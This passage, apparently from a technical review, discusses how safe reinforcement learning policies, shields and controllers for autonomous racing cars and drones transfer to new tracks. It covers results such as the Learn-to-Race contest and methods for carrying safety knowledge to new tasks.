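Whether a policy transfers to a new track depends partly on what the learner observes. CHEQ's learner observes the road relative to the car, so a left-hand bend produces much the same observations wherever it occurs. A learner that observed its map coordinates could learn to brake at particular coordinates, which would not help on another track.

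Evans and colleagues gave their small physical car 20 distance measurements from a laser scanner. After two laps of training on one track, it drove a second, smaller track without its shield. It took 10.1 seconds per lap at 1.5 m/s, while a learner trained in simulation took 12.8 seconds because it swerved more. Both learners could drive the new track, although the slow, constant speed made the task fairly easy.

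The difficulty of the new track also matters. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a learner trained on an S-shaped course and then drove two others. The table gives the typical distance from the intended path, in metres.

| Driver | S-curve (training) | Lane change (new) | Chicane (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.314 | 0.197 | 0.189 |
| Predictive controller | 0.474 | 0.112 | 0.135 |
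| Stanley controller | 1.666 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

The learned policy was more accurate on the new courses than on the one it had trained on, because the new ones curve more gently. This result doesn't show that it could handle a tighter bend. The Stanley controller, the type used with CHEQ, was by far the worst of the three on the S-curve but better than the learned policy on the gentle courses. Whether a learner or a controller performs better can therefore depend on the test tracks.

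Other recent results are more favourable to learning. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a one-tenth-scale car that trained in simulation and then drove unseen physical tracks without a map. Its laps were 26% faster than a classical geometric controller's, at a top speed of 2 m/s. In a separate test, it got round a right-angled corner at a constant 5 m/s, a speed beyond the limit of optimal grip.

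In drone racing, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) notes that earlier learners either failed on new courses or flew too slowly to compete. The paper's learner flew new courses without further training and outperformed the best model-based racing controllers.

A learner can also adjust a controller's settings and let the controller drive. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), the learner chooses how strongly a predictive controller weighs each of its objectives. Policies trained on the Monza circuit improved the score by 64 to 69% over the paper's baseline method on Laguna Seca, a circuit they had not been trained on. Each policy came from a single training run, so the small differences between them may be due to chance.

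### Whether the controller transfers

A controller has no training data that a new track could differ from, but it still needs information about the track. The Stanley controller needs the centre line. The controllers that Hildisch and colleagues improved on follow a racing line on a map, and the car uses the same map to find its position. On a new track, someone has to supply the map and the racing line before the car can race.

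Controllers that use a model of the car may also need new measurements. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) describes learners that trained on four physical tracks with resin-coated or asphalt floors, then had 15 minutes to adapt to polished concrete, where friction was 30 to 39% lower. For the two classical controllers in the comparison, the researchers measured the car's behaviour again and did some basic tuning.

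If a system relies on handovers, an engineer also has to test them on the new track. One way is to start the controller at many points, at the learner's typical speed for each point, and count how often it stays on the road.

### Whether the shield's model still holds

Evans and colleagues computed their shield's table of safe states from a map, so each track needs its own table. The shield also has to know where the car is, which they name as a limitation because it rules out tracks without a map. Their learner uses only the laser scan, so it could still drive on such a track, but without the shield.

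Even with a correct map, the shield's assumptions about grip may be wrong. The version for higher speeds uses a friction coefficient of 0.523, and at 4 m/s its friction rule allows a steering angle of up to 6 degrees. If the real coefficient were 35% lower, the same rule would allow only 3.9 degrees. A shield still using 0.523 would therefore allow a 5-degree turn, and the car would slide.

Robust shields allow for errors in estimated probabilities by using intervals, but they can tolerate a new road only if its probabilities lie within those intervals. Intervals estimated from data on dry tarmac can be very narrow and still all be wrong in the rain.

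### Removing the shield after training

An engineer may have to remove a shield because there is no valid model for the new track, or may want to because the shield is too slow or too cautious. A learner that was not penalized for the shield's corrections may still propose unsafe actions at that point because of action aliasing. If the shield always cut the learner's proposed speed from 6 m/s to 4 m/s in a certain bend, the car will enter that bend at 6 m/s once the shield is gone.

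Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a learner may come to depend on its filter in this way, as their unpenalised and lightly penalised quadrotor policies could do. They add that this dependence is harmless if the filter stays on after training.

Evans and colleagues trained their learners with a shield and a penalty of 1 for every intervention, then removed the shield for testing. In simulation at a constant 2 m/s, these learners completed more test laps than conventional learners on all four tracks, and in less time. On the scaled-down Monaco circuit, they completed 95% of laps, compared with 70% for the conventional learners, despite training for 6,000 steps rather than 40,000. In later experiments at variable speed, the learners trained with a shield were again more reliable, but slower.

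The penalty clearly works, but 5% of the Monaco laps failed even though the shield had prevented every crash on that track in training. One likely reason, as in Könighofer and colleagues' Snake games, is that a shielded learner gets no practice in dangerous states. This matters more on a new track, where its first guess at a bend is more likely to be wrong. Evans and colleagues' test on the second physical track is encouraging, but it was too short and slow to be conclusive.

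The alternative is to keep the shield, as Oh and colleagues do with their filter. They point out that if a filter is added only after training, the policy may repeatedly attempt actions that the filter rejects. For instance, it could keep steering towards a gap that the filter blocks it from entering, and make no progress.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots that compete against an opponent. The filter uses projection, with a learned safety critic to identify safe actions and a learned fallback policy for when no safe action is found. Because the filter is active throughout training, the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. Training with the filter solves the mismatch between training and use, but the filter still depends on the critic being accurate in the situations the robot meets.

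### The Learn-to-Race contest

The 2022 Learn-to-Race contest tested speed, safety and transfer together. *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports 733 submissions from 46 teams. In the first stage, agents drove the Thruxton circuit in Britain, where teams could practise without limit. In the second, agents had an hour on the Vegas North Road circuit, which was not in the simulator the teams had received.

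The contest's success rates cannot be compared directly with CHEQ's, because the two tests treat leaving the track differently. The contest divides each track into segments and measures the share completed. If two wheels leave the drivable area, the agent fails that segment and restarts from a standstill at the beginning of the next. With ten segments, a car that leaves the road once per lap scores 90%. The same car would score 0% in CHEQ's test, where leaving the track ends the run.

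The winners, Mares and colleagues, had expected a policy trained on raw camera images to memorise details of the training track, such as its textures. They instead trained soft actor-critic on outlines and patterns of motion, which should look similar on every track. The car drove slightly further before failing, but more slowly.

The team's winning rule-based system, guided by a network that located the road, at first averaged 70.9 km/h on the Vegas circuit. The camera's view limited its speed, because a tight bend might appear at any moment. The team then added a second network that recognised which zone of the track the car was in, and the average rose to 92.5 km/h.

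The second figure reflects more than transfer, because people drew the zones by hand for each track and adjusted them after studying the results of earlier attempts. The car also spent part of the practice hour collecting 4,500 images at no more than 36 km/h to train the zone network. The contest shows that a cautious controller with learned vision can adapt to a new track within an hour. It is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because a learner gets little experience in an hour.

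### Carrying safety knowledge to a new task

A designer can transfer only the knowledge of what to avoid, rather than a whole driving policy. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) extract this knowledge from tasks the learner has already solved. They identify actions that are much worse than the best available action in every earlier task. Driving into a wall is one, because it is bad whatever the destination. They use these actions to build a separate Q-function, the *safety prior*. When the learner explores a new task, it uses the prior to reject below-average actions with probability $\rho$ and picks others instead.

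The benefit depends on how often the prior recognises an unsafe action. If $n$ actions are available, $U$ of them are unsafe, and the prior has correctness $C$, exploration produces unsafe actions at the following fraction of the usual rate:

$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(nC - U)}{n - U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho = 0.95$, a perfect prior reduces unsafe exploration to 5% of the usual rate. A prior with 80% correctness reduces it to about 30%. At 25% correctness, the prior has no effect, and below that it makes exploration more dangerous than choosing actions at random.

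Karimpanal and colleagues tested whether a prior would still be useful after the layout of a grid world changed. In three versions they added or removed obstacles, and the old prior was a good starting point for learning a new one. In the fourth they moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right, and starting from the old prior was slightly worse than starting without one. They conclude that the prior is "not transferable in general". They measured the error in learning the new prior rather than collisions, so the test is only indirect evidence about safety.

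The fourth result probably has to do with how the grid world describes a state. The prior stores knowledge by position, so after the walls move, it still marks their old positions as dangerous. A prior based on distances to nearby walls might have remained useful, for the same reason that CHEQ's learner benefits from observations of the road relative to the car.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, transfer a policy called the *safe guide*. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory where safety violations are acceptable. It receives the safety costs but no reward for the eventual task, only an incentive to move around widely while staying within the cost limit. One guide can therefore be used for many later tasks.

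In the new task, a second policy, the student, begins each episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for imitating the guide, which shrinks as the student becomes safer. Because the guide takes over only after a violation, this method suits tasks where the cost budget allows a few small violations, but it would not suit a road where the first violation is a collision.

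Yang and colleagues tested the method in three Safety Gym environments with ten random seeds each. Only this method and an older one, EGPO, stayed safe throughout training, and EGPO used an expert already trained on the target task. Starting the learner from a pre-trained safe policy was not enough to keep it safe, because the policy changed as soon as it began training on the new reward. The student in Yang's method also learned to act safely without its guide, which EGPO's learner did not.

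The method has a proof that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the new task if both tasks have the same available actions, the new task's cost limit is no stricter, and states can be mapped between the tasks without changing any policy's expected cost. A new destination on the same roads can meet the last condition, but a wet road does not, because the same steering and braking lead to more accidents.
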